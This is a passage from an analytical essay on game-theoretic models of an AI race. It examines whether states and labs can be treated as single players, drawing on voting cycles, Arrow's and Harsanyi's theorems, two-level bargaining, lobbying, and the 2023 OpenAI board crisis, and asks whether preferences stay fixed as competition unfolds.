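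The players knew more about AI than most people do. In at least 10 sessions, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Some groups came from AI companies, think tanks and university courses.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, but they give no count. After such an agreement, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. Companies often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every session.

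The format may have produced some of this seemingly strong support for the bleaker models. Sessions lasted under five hours on average, and teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Near the end of a session, a team has little reason to cooperate, like a player in the known last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The designers also built the game so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early, which partly explains why governments fell behind.

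The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper with one other researcher. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions and otherwise relied largely on memory. They report that players representing China tended to take safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States. But the players were mostly young, educated people from Europe and North America, so the finding shows how such people imagine the Chinese government would act.

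Role-play is more useful for finding actions that the formal models leave out. Teams regularly stole one another's research, and in "quite a few games" the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In most of the formal models, the side that is behind can only race or hold back. If it can also steal the leader's system, a lead is worth less, and if it can attack, racing ahead is dangerous even when the AI is safe. Both possibilities would lower the payoff from racing, but the sessions don't show by how much. The designers set each team's victory conditions, so a team that raced was pursuing an assigned goal, which may not have been what the government or company it represented would have wanted.

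## Whether a state or a lab can be treated as one player

*Intelligence Rising* could give each team its own victory conditions, but nobody sets them for a real government or lab. A model that gives the United States a payoff of 6 for joint restraint and 6.6 for racing alone assumes that the country ranks those outcomes consistently. International relations theorists call this the unitary-actor assumption, because it treats a president, Congress, security agencies, companies and voters as one player, though each may rank the outcomes differently. Every model leaves out detail, but the more serious objection is that a group may have no consistent ranking even if every member has one, and then no set of payoffs can describe what the group does.

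Abraham and colleagues apply the assumption to companies as well as governments. In their model, each government sets national priorities and its companies follow them. They do not list disagreement inside a government as a limitation, but Roussel and colleagues do, under the heading "nested games". They note that the party in power in the United States is also trying to keep the presidency, which is up for election every four years, and may make short-term choices that go against the country's long-term interests.

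### Three factions and no common ranking

Suppose a government has three equally strong factions and three options. It can race (R), accept a verified limit that also binds its rival (L), or pause at home whatever the rival does (P).

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | R | L | P |
| Arms control | L | P | R |
| Domestic | P | R | L |

The security faction wants to win, would settle for a limit on both sides, and fears a one-sided pause. The arms control faction wants the limit and sees racing as the worst outcome. The domestic faction wants a pause to protect jobs, but it objects so strongly to foreign inspectors that it would rather race than accept a verified limit.

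If the factions vote on two options at a time, R beats L with the votes of the security and domestic factions. L beats P with the votes of the security and arms control factions. P beats R with the votes of the arms control and domestic factions. A payoff function for this government would have to give R a higher number than L, L a higher number than P, and P a higher number than R, which is impossible.

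The government will still choose an option, but which one depends on the order of the votes and on whether the factions look ahead. Suppose L faces P first, and the winner faces R. If the factions vote for the option they like better at each stage, L wins the first vote and R wins the second. When factions vote this way, the option that enters last always wins. Factions that look ahead see that L would lose to R and that P would beat R, so they treat the first vote as a choice between R and P. The arms control and domestic factions then both vote for P, and the country pauses. A rival that knew every faction's ranking still could not predict the outcome without knowing the voting procedure and how far ahead the factions think.

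Such cycles may not be common. If each faction were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6 percent, would produce a cycle. Real rankings are not random, however. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that cycles cannot occur if the options fall along a line and each member likes an option less the further it is from that member's favourite. Here the line might run from racing, through the limit, to the pause. The domestic faction does not fit this pattern because it ranks the middle option last. If its ranking were P-L-R, L would beat both alternatives, P would beat R, and the government as a whole would behave like the arms control faction.

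A cycle also needs at least three options. In the RAND model, a country chooses between two paces, so for any given belief about its rival, an odd number of factions will always produce a majority for one pace. A cycle becomes possible when a modeller adds a realistic third choice, such as a pause at home or a treaty.

### From rankings to a weighted sum

A different voting rule would not solve the problem in general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also satisfy three modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group; the group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two; and no member dictates the group's ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* entry concludes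 that a society cannot in general base its decisions on a common preference.

The theorem shows only that every such procedure fails for some sets of rankings, so a particular government may still have a consistent ranking. It also doesn't rule out a consistent ranking when one leader decides a country's AI policy alone. A modeller can then use that leader's payoffs, but they describe what the leader wants rather than what is good for the country.

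Arrow's procedures use only rankings. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 also uses how strongly people prefer one option to another, as shown by the gambles they would accept. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) states the result as a formula:

group payoff = *a*₁ × (payoff of member 1) + *a*₂ × (payoff of member 2) + … + *b*

The *a*'s are the members' weights and *b* is a constant. The formula holds if the members and the group all choose by expected value and the group never goes against a unanimous preference. The paper also shows that the formula holds approximately if the group departs from unanimous preferences only slightly.

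A weighted sum of the factions' payoffs can rank R, L and P even when a majority vote cannot. The payoffs below preserve each faction's ranking and add how strongly it prefers one option to another.

| | R | L | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Arms control | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Domestic | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum with equal weights | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| Sum with the domestic faction's payoffs doubled | 14 | 16 | 24 |

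With equal weights, the government prefers the mutual limit. Doubling the domestic faction's payoffs makes the pause the best option, even though the faction would make the same choices and accept the same gambles as before. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the general point that Harsanyi's theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's payoffs has a meaning of its own. A modeller therefore needs a common scale for the factions' payoffs, which their choices don't provide.

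The theorem also does not prove that a state has a payoff function. *Measure of Morality* (2025) presents the group's consistent preferences over gambles as one of the theorem's assumptions. Harsanyi was describing how a fair-minded planner should weigh people's interests, and the theorem does not show whether real governments behave this way.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem implicitly assumes everyone uses the same probabilities and fails if people use their own, a problem that is especially relevant to AI. Suppose, as in the RAND example, that acceleration brings an expected gain of 1.6. One faction thinks acceleration also has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, which it counts as a loss of 10. Another puts the chance at 50 percent but counts the disaster as a loss of only 2. Both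 factions expect a loss of 1, which is less than the gain, so both want to accelerate. A single player with their average belief, 30 percent, and their average loss, 6, expects a loss of 1.8 and holds back, even though both factions want to accelerate.

The modeller could instead average the factions' expected losses. The result would be 1, which preserves their agreement, but it would no longer contain a single belief about the danger. To work out how the country would respond to new evidence, the modeller would have to consider the factions separately again.

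### When the simplification is defensible

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison argued that American and Soviet actions in the Cuban missile crisis came partly from organisational routines and bargaining among officials, and not from one mind weighing costs and benefits. Krasner, in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), replied that this view undermines democratic accountability, because voting a leader out achieves little if the successor will be caught in the same routines. He also argued that American presidents choose their senior officials and can overrule agencies on matters they care about.

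That is a good reason to expect more unity on a race to AGI than on an obscure regulation. The argument is weaker where private companies do the work and a president has to persuade or compel them. A leader may also start paying attention too late, after agencies and companies have already committed the country to a pace.

Another defence of the single-player assumption is that a government can behave like one player even when its officials disagree. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued this in a 1988 conference paper, *A State with Bureaucratic Politics is Representable as a Unitary Rational Actor*. In the simplest case, officials bargain to the outcome that maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs, with the same weights for every decision. The government then behaves as if it had one set of payoffs, although no official has those payoffs.

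The cycle can return if each faction's weight depends on which two options are being compared. Suppose the security faction decides between racing and a mutual limit, because that is a military matter. The arms control faction decides between the limit and a pause, and the domestic faction decides between a pause and racing. They choose racing over the limit, the limit over a pause, and a pause over racing. A sensible-looking division of responsibilities can therefore produce the same cycle as majority voting, however strong each faction's preferences are.

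Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explicitly treats each state as one player, but for a limited purpose. He asks why two states would fight when a settlement would spare both of them the losses of war. One possible answer is that leaders benefit from war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon considers such explanations "very important empirically" but sets them aside, and says in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for his subject. This lets him identify reasons for war that would remain even if each state were a single rational player, chiefly private information and the inability to make binding promises.

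The same approach is useful for AI. If two perfectly unified countries would race because neither can trust the other's promise, replacing selfish leaders with public-spirited ones would not be enough to stop them. But a model built for this purpose can't show that an agreement would hold between real governments. Suppose the shared cost *c* in the RAND example is 2, so that two unified countries could sustain restraint. A leader who enjoys the whole gain from acceleration but bears only half the cost, perhaps because the rest falls after the leader has left office, weighs a gain of 1.6 against a cost of 1 and accelerates. Two such leaders would sustain restraint only if *c* were above 3.2.

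Fearon also argues that most issues between states are complex enough to divide or trade, and that when one is effectively indivisible, the cause lies in domestic politics and similar mechanisms. If a government says it can accept no inspectors at all, for example, a modeller should ask which domestic group makes a partial concession impossible.

### Weights and vetoes

The RAND example shows how internal rules can change the game between two countries. Suppose each country has an ambitious faction that puts *c* at 1 and a cautious faction that puts it at 2, and the factions agree on everything else. The gain from accelerating is still 1.6. If the cautious faction has weight *w*, the country acts as though *c* were 1 + *w*. With equal weights, *c* is effectively 1.5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Once *w* is above 0.6, *c* exceeds the gain from accelerating, and the game becomes a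 coordination game.

A veto has a different effect from a large weight. In the table, both countries use the same rule.

| How each country decides | Acts as though *c* were | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Cautious faction has 70 percent of the weight | 1.7 | Coordination game |
| Cautious faction can veto acceleration | 2 | Coordination game |
| Ambitious faction can veto restraint | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |

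A country in which the cautious faction has 70 percent of the weight will hold back only if it is more than 94 percent sure that its rival will too. If the cautious faction has a veto, being 80 percent sure is enough. The veto does not help if both countries expect a race, because the cautious faction then also wants to accelerate.

In all four cases, a modeller can still treat the country as one player by choosing the right value of *c*. This stops working if each faction can veto any change of pace. Suppose the rival is certain to hold back. The cautious faction blocks acceleration if the country is at the baseline pace, and the ambitious faction blocks a slowdown if it is already accelerating. The country keeps whichever pace it starts with, although each faction's preferences are the same in both cases, so no payoffs for the two outcomes can predict its choice. The political scientist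 George Tsebelis developed a general theory of such "veto players", in which policy becomes harder to change as the number of players with a veto grows or their preferences move further apart.

Internal checks can therefore make a race harder to start and, once it has started, harder to stop. A proposal to give a safety agency a veto over AI projects needs to specify what the agency could block. A power to stop new training runs would slow a race already under way, while a power to object to policy changes might keep it going.

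### Agreements that need approval at home

Governments that negotiate a limit on AI also need people at home to accept it. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam describes international negotiation as a "two-level game", in which negotiators bargain with each other at one level and with their own constituents at the other. A country's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that would gain enough support at home. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

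Suppose two countries are negotiating how many times a year foreign inspectors may visit each large data centre. Country 1 wants enough visits to catch cheating and would accept 4 to 10 a year. Country 2 worries about espionage and would accept 2 to 7. They can agree on any number from 4 to 7. The table adds a legislature in country 1 that must ratify the agreement.

| What country 1's legislature requires | Country 1 accepts | Country 2 accepts | Possible agreements |
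|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more than the negotiators do | 4–10 | 2–7 | 4–7 |
| At least 6 visits | 6–10 | 2–7 | 6–7 |
| At least 8 visits | 8–10 | 2–7 | None |
| At least 8 visits, with less intrusive inspections | 8–10 | 2–9 | 8–9 |

When the legislature requires 8 visits, no deal is possible, even though both governments would accept anything from 4 to 7. A model with one payoff function per country, based on the negotiators' preferences, would predict an agreement. If inspectors could check how a data centre is being used without seeing its secrets, country 2 might accept up to 9 visits, which would make a deal possible (last row).

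A somewhat strict legislature can also be an advantage. When it requires 6 visits, country 1's negotiators can truthfully say that they can't accept fewer, and country 2 has to concede. Putnam took this idea from Thomas Schelling. This advantage gives negotiators a reason to exaggerate how strict their legislatures are, and if both sides do so, they may miss a deal that both legislatures would have approved.

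Putnam also distinguished deliberately breaking an agreement from "involuntary defection", in which a government cannot deliver what it promised. The models of commitment discussed earlier deal almost entirely with deliberate cheating. Inspections and threats can deter a government from cheating, but they don't enable it to keep a promise after it loses the necessary vote at home.

In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, the outcome depends on the 67th most willing senator, who is usually more sceptical than the median senator. A president can avoid this vote by making an executive agreement, but a successor can leave it more easily than a treaty.

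Putnam counted as ratification any domestic decision that an agreement needs in order to take effect, whether or not it involves a vote. The idea therefore also applies to China, where security agencies or powerful ministries could obstruct a deal. AI labs might have a similar power in either country, since they run many of the systems that inspectors would want to examine. If the labs could easily evade an agreement, it would not restrain anyone, even if it had passed every formal vote.

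### Whether governments follow their publics

Opinion polls show one large division inside states. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries, including the United States and China. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

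A proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first, a gap roughly four times as large as the others. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. In China the preference was weaker and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and industry leadership, fits public preferences worst of the approaches they compare, even among American respondents.

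They also find that people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs emphasize safety less than others. If such people have more influence on policy, a government could emphasize safety less than most of its citizens would. In the running example, a cautious public with *c* at 2 and an influential minority with *c* at 1 would produce a prisoner's dilemma whenever the public's preferences had less than 60 percent of the weight in the government's decision.

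The survey provides limited evidence about a race to AGI because its questions concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and respondents did not have to say how much safety they would give up to stay ahead of a rival country. The results also offer little support for a treaty, since Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones and Americans had no clear preference. A government that followed public opinion might regulate its own labs strictly and still avoid an agreement with its rival.

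Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a prohibition and employs two of the paper's co-authors, published the poll. Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates it, but the result they report is that 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. A person can hold that view and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

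They use such polls to support their claim that governments increasingly recognise the danger. They acknowledge that public concern does not necessarily change policy, but their model does not include how voters influence policy.

### Lobbying, capture and the threat to leave

Lobbying could explain part of the gap between voters and governments. Economists often model it with an objective that Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman introduced in *Protection for Sale* (1994), a paper on trade policy. The government chooses the policy that maximises

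contributions from organised groups + *a* × total welfare

where *a* is how much the government values a unit of public welfare relative to a unit of contributions. Each organised group tells the government how much it will contribute under each possible policy, and the government then chooses.

Suppose *c* is 2 and the rival country is holding back, so accelerating would lower a country's total payoff by 0.4. Suppose also that the labs would gain 0.6 and everyone else would lose 1. Accelerating would lower the government's own payoff by 0.4*a*, and the labs would pay up to 0.6 to make up for it, which is enough if *a* is below 1.5. When *a* is 1, for example, they can contribute just over 0.4, keep nearly 0.2 of their gain, and get a policy that harms the country.

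If everyone else were organised too, they would pay up to 1 to prevent acceleration, and the labs would lose. In the standard version of the model, the government acts as though it gave organised groups a weight of 1 + *a* and everyone else a weight of *a*. A lobbied government can therefore still behave like a single player with consistent payoffs, as Achen's argument would suggest, but it would be a mistake to treat those payoffs as the national interest.

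Contributions may not be the labs' main source of influence. Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi (1999) applied the model to American trade protection and found that the government put many times more weight on welfare than on contributions. If the same held for AI, the labs in this example could not buy acceleration, but they might persuade officials that the danger was smaller. If officials believed that *c* was 1.5 instead of 2, acceleration would seem to raise the country's payoff by 0.1, and even a government that cared only about welfare would choose it. Governments depend on labs for much of what they know about frontier systems, so persuasion seems at least as plausible a source of influence as money.

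Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, summarising their research in *ProMarket*, describe AI regulation as a two-level game between governments and companies. Within a country, the government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply with the rules or evade them, and the government decides whether to step up enforcement or tolerate the evasion. Companies can also leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China. At the global level, governments compete for AI investment and companies play them off against each other.

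Their examples of regulatory capture are technology companies' influence over Ireland's privacy regulator and the French lab Mistral's partial success in shaping European rules. "Regulatory arbitrage" means moving operations to a country with weaker rules. Their account has no formulas, but a small example shows how arbitrage can weaken regulation even without regulatory capture.

Suppose hosting a lab is worth 1 to a country, and a safety rule would reduce the country's expected loss from catastrophe by 1.5 if the lab stayed and complied. If the lab moved abroad and carried on as before, the country would lose the 1 and be no safer, because the danger is shared. The government should impose the rule only if it thinks the lab is more than 40 percent likely to stay. Otherwise it would leave the lab unregulated, and an observer could easily mistake that decision for regulatory capture.

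Countries can solve arbitrage by adopting the same rule, since the lab would have nowhere better to go, but if the obstacle is capture, a common rule may simply spread the labs' preferred policy. Lancieri and colleagues warn that international harmonisation could come about because companies push for weak rules everywhere. They expect fragmented national regimes in the short to medium term, with cooperation where countries gain economically from it.

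Lancieri and colleagues' main American example also shows that it can be hard to say what "the United States" wants. In January 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order that rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures. A provision in a bill before Congress would then have stopped US states from regulating AI for ten years. They treat both as moves by a major jurisdiction towards its industry's interests. But the Senate removed the provision in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. A modeller using one American player would have had to change that player's payoffs within a few months, although the preferences of the president, the Senate and the states may not have changed.

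### Boards, staff and investors

The people who control a lab can disagree about how bad a disaster would be, so treating a lab as one player can be a problem too, even if it may seem safer than for a state because labs are smaller and have a chief executive. Investors' financial losses are limited to their stake in the company, though they would also suffer from a wider catastrophe as citizens. Employees may worry more about the systems they build, or they may own shares and want the price to rise.

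In the earlier worked example of two labs dividing their budgets between speed and safety, each lab valued a safe win at 1 and counted a disaster as a loss of 1. Suppose instead that investors count a disaster as a loss of 0.5 and staff count it as a loss of 3.5.

| Who controls the labs | Share of budget spent on speed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Investors at both labs | 25% | 25% |
| Staff at one lab, investors at the other | 14% and 21% | 18% |
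| Staff and investors with equal weight at both labs | 14% | 14% |
| Staff at both labs | 10% | 10% |

Giving staff control of just one lab lowers the risk from 25 to 18 percent. Part of the improvement comes from the other lab, whose investors spend less on speed because their rival does too. The staff-controlled lab spends more on speed than it would if staff controlled both labs, because it has to compete with a lab controlled by investors.

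OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023 is the best-known conflict of this kind. The company's non-profit board, whose duty was to the organisation's mission and not to its investors, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

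The board had full formal authority over the company. It lost because the staff could leave and an investor was ready to employ them, so a model that based the lab's payoffs on its formal structure would have represented the wrong player. The episode is weak evidence about safety preferences, because the board did not say it had acted over a safety dispute. It also counts against assuming that staff are the cautious faction, since nearly all employees sided with the chief executive and many had shares they hoped to sell.

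Other employees have publicly asked for more caution. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for the right to warn the public about risks from AI without retaliation. They argued that companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that internal arrangements were not enough to change this. Thirteen people are too few to show what most employees think, but their complaint bears on what models assume about information. If employees can speak freely, a regulator or rival may learn from them sooner that a lab is secretly accelerating, which makes cheating less attractive.

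### What the extra detail costs

A modeller can represent all these divisions, but each one needs numbers that nobody has measured. The one-shot RAND model has four quantities: the two prizes, the slower country's chance of winning, and the catastrophe cost. If the countries can have different prizes and costs, there are seven. If each country also has two factions with their own prizes and costs, and a weight for the factions' relative influence, there are fifteen. The modeller must also choose whether to combine the factions' preferences through weights, votes or vetoes.

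As with freely chosen starting beliefs, the extra freedom makes the model harder to prove wrong. In the example with *c* at 1 and 2, a modeler can explain a race with a cautious weight of 0.5 and restraint with a weight of 0.7. Roussel and colleagues warn that complicating their own model could make it more opaque and less widely applicable.

Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, describe the same choice in research on government agencies. Treating an agency as a unified whole can explain its overall performance well, but it hides internal conflicts. They favour studying the individuals because this yields specific mechanisms that researchers can check. Checking them requires evidence about the individuals, which is easier to get for a public agency than for a national security council or a private lab.

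A modeller can often check whether the detail is needed before adding it. In the RAND example, the test is whether the factions' values of *c* fall on both sides of 1.6. If they are 0.5 and 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma under any set of weights and with a veto for either faction. If they are 2 and 4, it is always a coordination game, but the internal rules still affect how much trust a country needs before it holds back. It must be more than 80 percent sure of its rival if the less cautious faction decides, and more than 40 percent sure if the more cautious one does. When the values fall on both sides, as with 1 and 2, the modeller should report the weight at which the result changes and look for independent evidence of the actual weight. Past decisions on which the same factions disagreed, such as export controls on AI chips, could provide that evidence. If the cautious faction usually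 lost those disputes, a modeller who gives it more than 60 percent of the weight should have a good explanation.

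## Whether preferences can be treated as fixed

Past disputes over chip exports can help a modeller predict a government's next decision only if the government still wants the same things. Nearly all the models discussed so far assume that it does. The modeller sets the payoffs before play begins, and nothing the players do changes them. But over years of competition on AI, governments make speeches, join alliances, spend billions and learn what their rivals are like. Any of these could change how much they want to win.

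### How a race could change what players want

In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt made the general objection to theories that take states' interests as given and study only the behaviour that follows from them. In his account, states learn whether they are enemies or friends by dealing with one another, and their interests depend on what they learn. For example, the United States sees British missiles very differently from Soviet ones.

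In the RAND model, Wendt's point applies most directly to *B*, the payoff to a country whose rival builds AGI first. If the rival were Britain, the United States might value *B* almost as highly as *A*, the payoff from building AGI first. Two countries that had spent ten years sabotaging each other's projects would probably value *B* much less than two that had spent those years sharing them.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied a similar concern to AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race, of running one, and of somebody winning it. They argued that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages haste and makes cooperation harder.

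Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that believing in an AI race can create one. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response, which seems to confirm that the race was real. They also think governments overestimate the benefit of winning, because AI knowledge spreads to competitors. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later.

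The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes how the idea of an AI race narrows the policies that governments will consider. They come to treat questions with several reasonable answers, such as how strictly to test new systems, as matters of national survival, and light regulation seems the only patriotic choice. He finds a similar but weaker pattern in China, whose 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri acknowledges that Beijing's deliberations are closed, so scholars have to infer its motives from public statements and successive versions of the rules.

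None of this work measures whether race talk changes what governments want. Part of Abiri's explanation is that officials and companies use the language of national security strategically. In 2025, for instance, Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models and said this would protect national security. A lab that had always wanted lighter rules could make that argument without anyone's preferences changing. Race talk also does not always persuade. Arbel and Tokson report that advertisements for the ten-year ban on state AI laws warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate still rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

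Race talk could also affect behaviour through beliefs alone. In the RAND example with a shared catastrophe cost *c* of 2, a country holds back if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too. If hostile speeches cut its confidence from 90 to 70 percent, it races, although its preferences have not changed. Inspections or a credible promise could persuade it to stop. If the speeches instead leave its confidence alone but raise *A* from 10 to 13, the gain from accelerating rises from 1.6 to 2.2, which is more than *c*. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the country races even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

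Most of Arbel and Tokson's argument is about beliefs. A country that reads its rival's investment as aggression has changed its beliefs about the rival, and a country that overrates the prize has made a factual mistake. Wendt's objection is more fundamental because, if he is right, a country's preferences could change even if all its beliefs were accurate.

### Why modellers hold preferences fixed

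The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker gave the classic defence of fixed preferences in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and other constraints. They thought economists appealed to a change in taste mainly when they had trouble explaining behaviour in other ways.

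People who listen to a lot of classical music usually come to enjoy it more. Stigler and Becker explained this as a gain in skill rather than a change in taste. The listener's desire for musical enjoyment is the same as before, but an hour of listening now produces more of it. A modeller could describe two cooperating countries in the same way. Each has always wanted security and prosperity, and ten years of shared projects have made coming second less of a threat to either, so *B* has risen without any change in their ultimate aims.

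Much of the dispute therefore depends on what a modeller means by a preference. Models of an AI race assign payoffs to outcomes such as "the rival builds AGI first", which matter to a government mostly for their consequences. Those payoffs can change even if the government's deepest aims do not. Stigler and Becker's defence supports treating those aims as fixed, but it does not justify keeping *B* at 2 for a decade.

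The political scientist Jeffry Frieden defended fixed preferences as a method in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations* (1999). A state's behaviour depends on what it wants and on its circumstances, so an analyst who lets both vary at once cannot tell which caused a change. Frieden recommended holding preferences constant within any one analysis and treating their origins as a separate and equally serious subject. He also warned against inferring preferences from behaviour, because a country that arms itself may want to dominate its neighbours or may only be afraid of them.

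A modeller who lets preferences change freely can explain any choice. Suppose a country raced in two years and held back in two others. If the modeller gives it a new value of *c* each year, the model will fit all four choices, but it would have fitted any other four as well, and it can't predict the fifth. Keeping preferences fixed doesn't remove this problem if the modeller can choose the country's beliefs just as freely. Either kind of model becomes testable only when the modeller specifies in advance what would change the preferences or beliefs, and by how much.

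### A new belief or a new preference

Even a modeller who looked for evidence would find the matter hard to settle. The catastrophe cost *c* is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. If a government puts the probability at 5 percent and the loss at 20, *c* is 1. The government might later behave as though *c* were 1.4. In the RAND example, an observer might notice this because keeping the government to an agreement now takes a fine of just over 0.2, when it used to take more than 0.6.

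| | Probability | Loss | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| After a change of belief | 7% | 20 | 1.4 |
| After a change of preference | 5% | 28 | 1.4 |

As with the lab that held back in the earlier example, an observer would need evidence beyond the government's behaviour in the race to tell which of the two has changed.

A government's stated reasons are the easiest evidence to find of whether it is acting on a belief or a preference. Citing a new test result suggests a belief, while saying that the country owes more to future generations suggests a preference. But governments choose their reasons to suit an audience, and one that wants to placate a rival may speak of shared danger whether or not it believes the danger is real.

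Choices about other risks are harder to fake. Suppose the same government could spend 0.5 to remove a 2 percent risk of a laboratory-made pandemic that it considers just as bad as an AI catastrophe. If its loss from a catastrophe is 20, its expected loss from the pandemic risk is 0.4, so it won't remove the risk. If its loss from a catastrophe has risen to 28, the expected loss is 0.56, so it will. A government that has only become more worried about AI would not change its pandemic policy.

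The government's reaction to new evidence can also help an observer tell the two cases apart, but the evidence has to be strong. Suppose a test produces a result that is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. The government that started at 7 percent moves to about 13 percent, which raises its *c* to 2.62. The one that started at 5 percent moves to about 9.5 percent, which raises its *c* to 2.67. No observer could distinguish these values. If both governments accepted an assessment that the probability was exactly 6 percent, however, *c* would be 1.2 for the first and 1.68 for the second. Only the second would be above the example's threshold of 1.6 and keep an agreement without a fine.

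### Learning that looks like a change of preference

The most conservative way to let behaviour change is to keep preferences fixed and let players learn about the risk as they go. They can learn about it by racing, but may not if they hold back.

Suppose two countries think there is a 35 percent chance that advanced AI is dangerous, and that acceleration would then lower each country's payoff by 4. Their *c* is 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, which is below 1.6, so they race. Each round of racing has a 50 percent chance of producing a frightening but harmless incident if AI is dangerous, and no chance if it isn't. After one quiet round, they lower their estimate of the chance of danger to 21 percent, and *c* falls to 0.85. After a second, *c* falls to 0.47. An incident would prove that AI is dangerous and raise *c* to 4. Each country would then hold back if it were more than 40 percent sure that its rival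 would too.

As rounds pass without an incident, the two countries reasonably conclude that racing is less dangerous than they had thought, so deterring them takes larger and larger fines. An outsider might think instead that racing had made them value winning more. An incident could help distinguish the two explanations, because countries that had only revised their estimate of the risk would become cautious at once, while countries that had come to value winning more might carry on.

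### When restraint changes the payoffs

Payoffs can also depend directly on past play. In the RAND example with *A* at 10, *x* at 0.3 and *c* at 1.4, *B* could start at 2 and rise by 1 after every round in which both countries hold back, because each has become less afraid of what the other would do if it came first.

| *B* | Each, if both hold back | A country that accelerates alone | Each, if both accelerate | Game |
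|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6.2 | 4.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.1 | Borderline |
| 4 | 7 | 6.8 | 5.6 | Coordination game |

Two rounds of joint restraint therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. But countries that look only at the current round never reach that second game. When *B* is 2, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both race in the first round and *B* stays at 2.

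A temporary fine could start joint restraint. If the fine were a little over 0.2 and lasted two rounds, each country would hold back as long as it expected the other to. *B* would then reach 4, and joint restraint could continue after the fine ended. If *B* were fixed at 2, racing would resume as soon as the fine ended. This is one of the few cases in which fixed and changing payoffs lead to clearly different predictions, and observing what countries do after an agreement expires would test them.

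Countries may not need the fine if they foresee the change. Suppose AGI will arrive in one of the next three rounds, each equally likely, and the countries receive the payoffs for that round. If either country accelerates, both race in all later rounds. If both hold back throughout, each expects 6.5. A country that accelerates in the first round expects 5.1, and one that waits until the second expects 5.9. In the third round, a country gets 7 if both hold back and 6.8 if it accelerates alone. Neither country gains by being the first to accelerate in any round, even though the first round on its own is a prisoner's dilemma.

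If payoffs were fixed, the countries would race in the known last round and, expecting that, in every round before it. Rising payoffs prevent this by making the last round a coordination game, in which each country prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint. The countries still have to trust each other, because racing from the start remains an equilibrium.

Preferences also have to change in both countries. If *B* rises for country 1 but stays at 2 for country 2, country 2 will accelerate in the last round, country 1 will accelerate in response, and restraint will unravel again. A government therefore gains nothing from coming to trust its rival unless the rival has changed too.

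Past play can also change payoffs in the opposite direction. Racing creates companies, jobs and military plans that depend on winning, which could raise *A*. Suppose *c* is 2 and two countries race out of mistrust, although both would prefer joint restraint. If each round of racing adds 1 to *A*, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma after three rounds. Better inspections could have stopped the race at the beginning but would no longer be enough to stop it.

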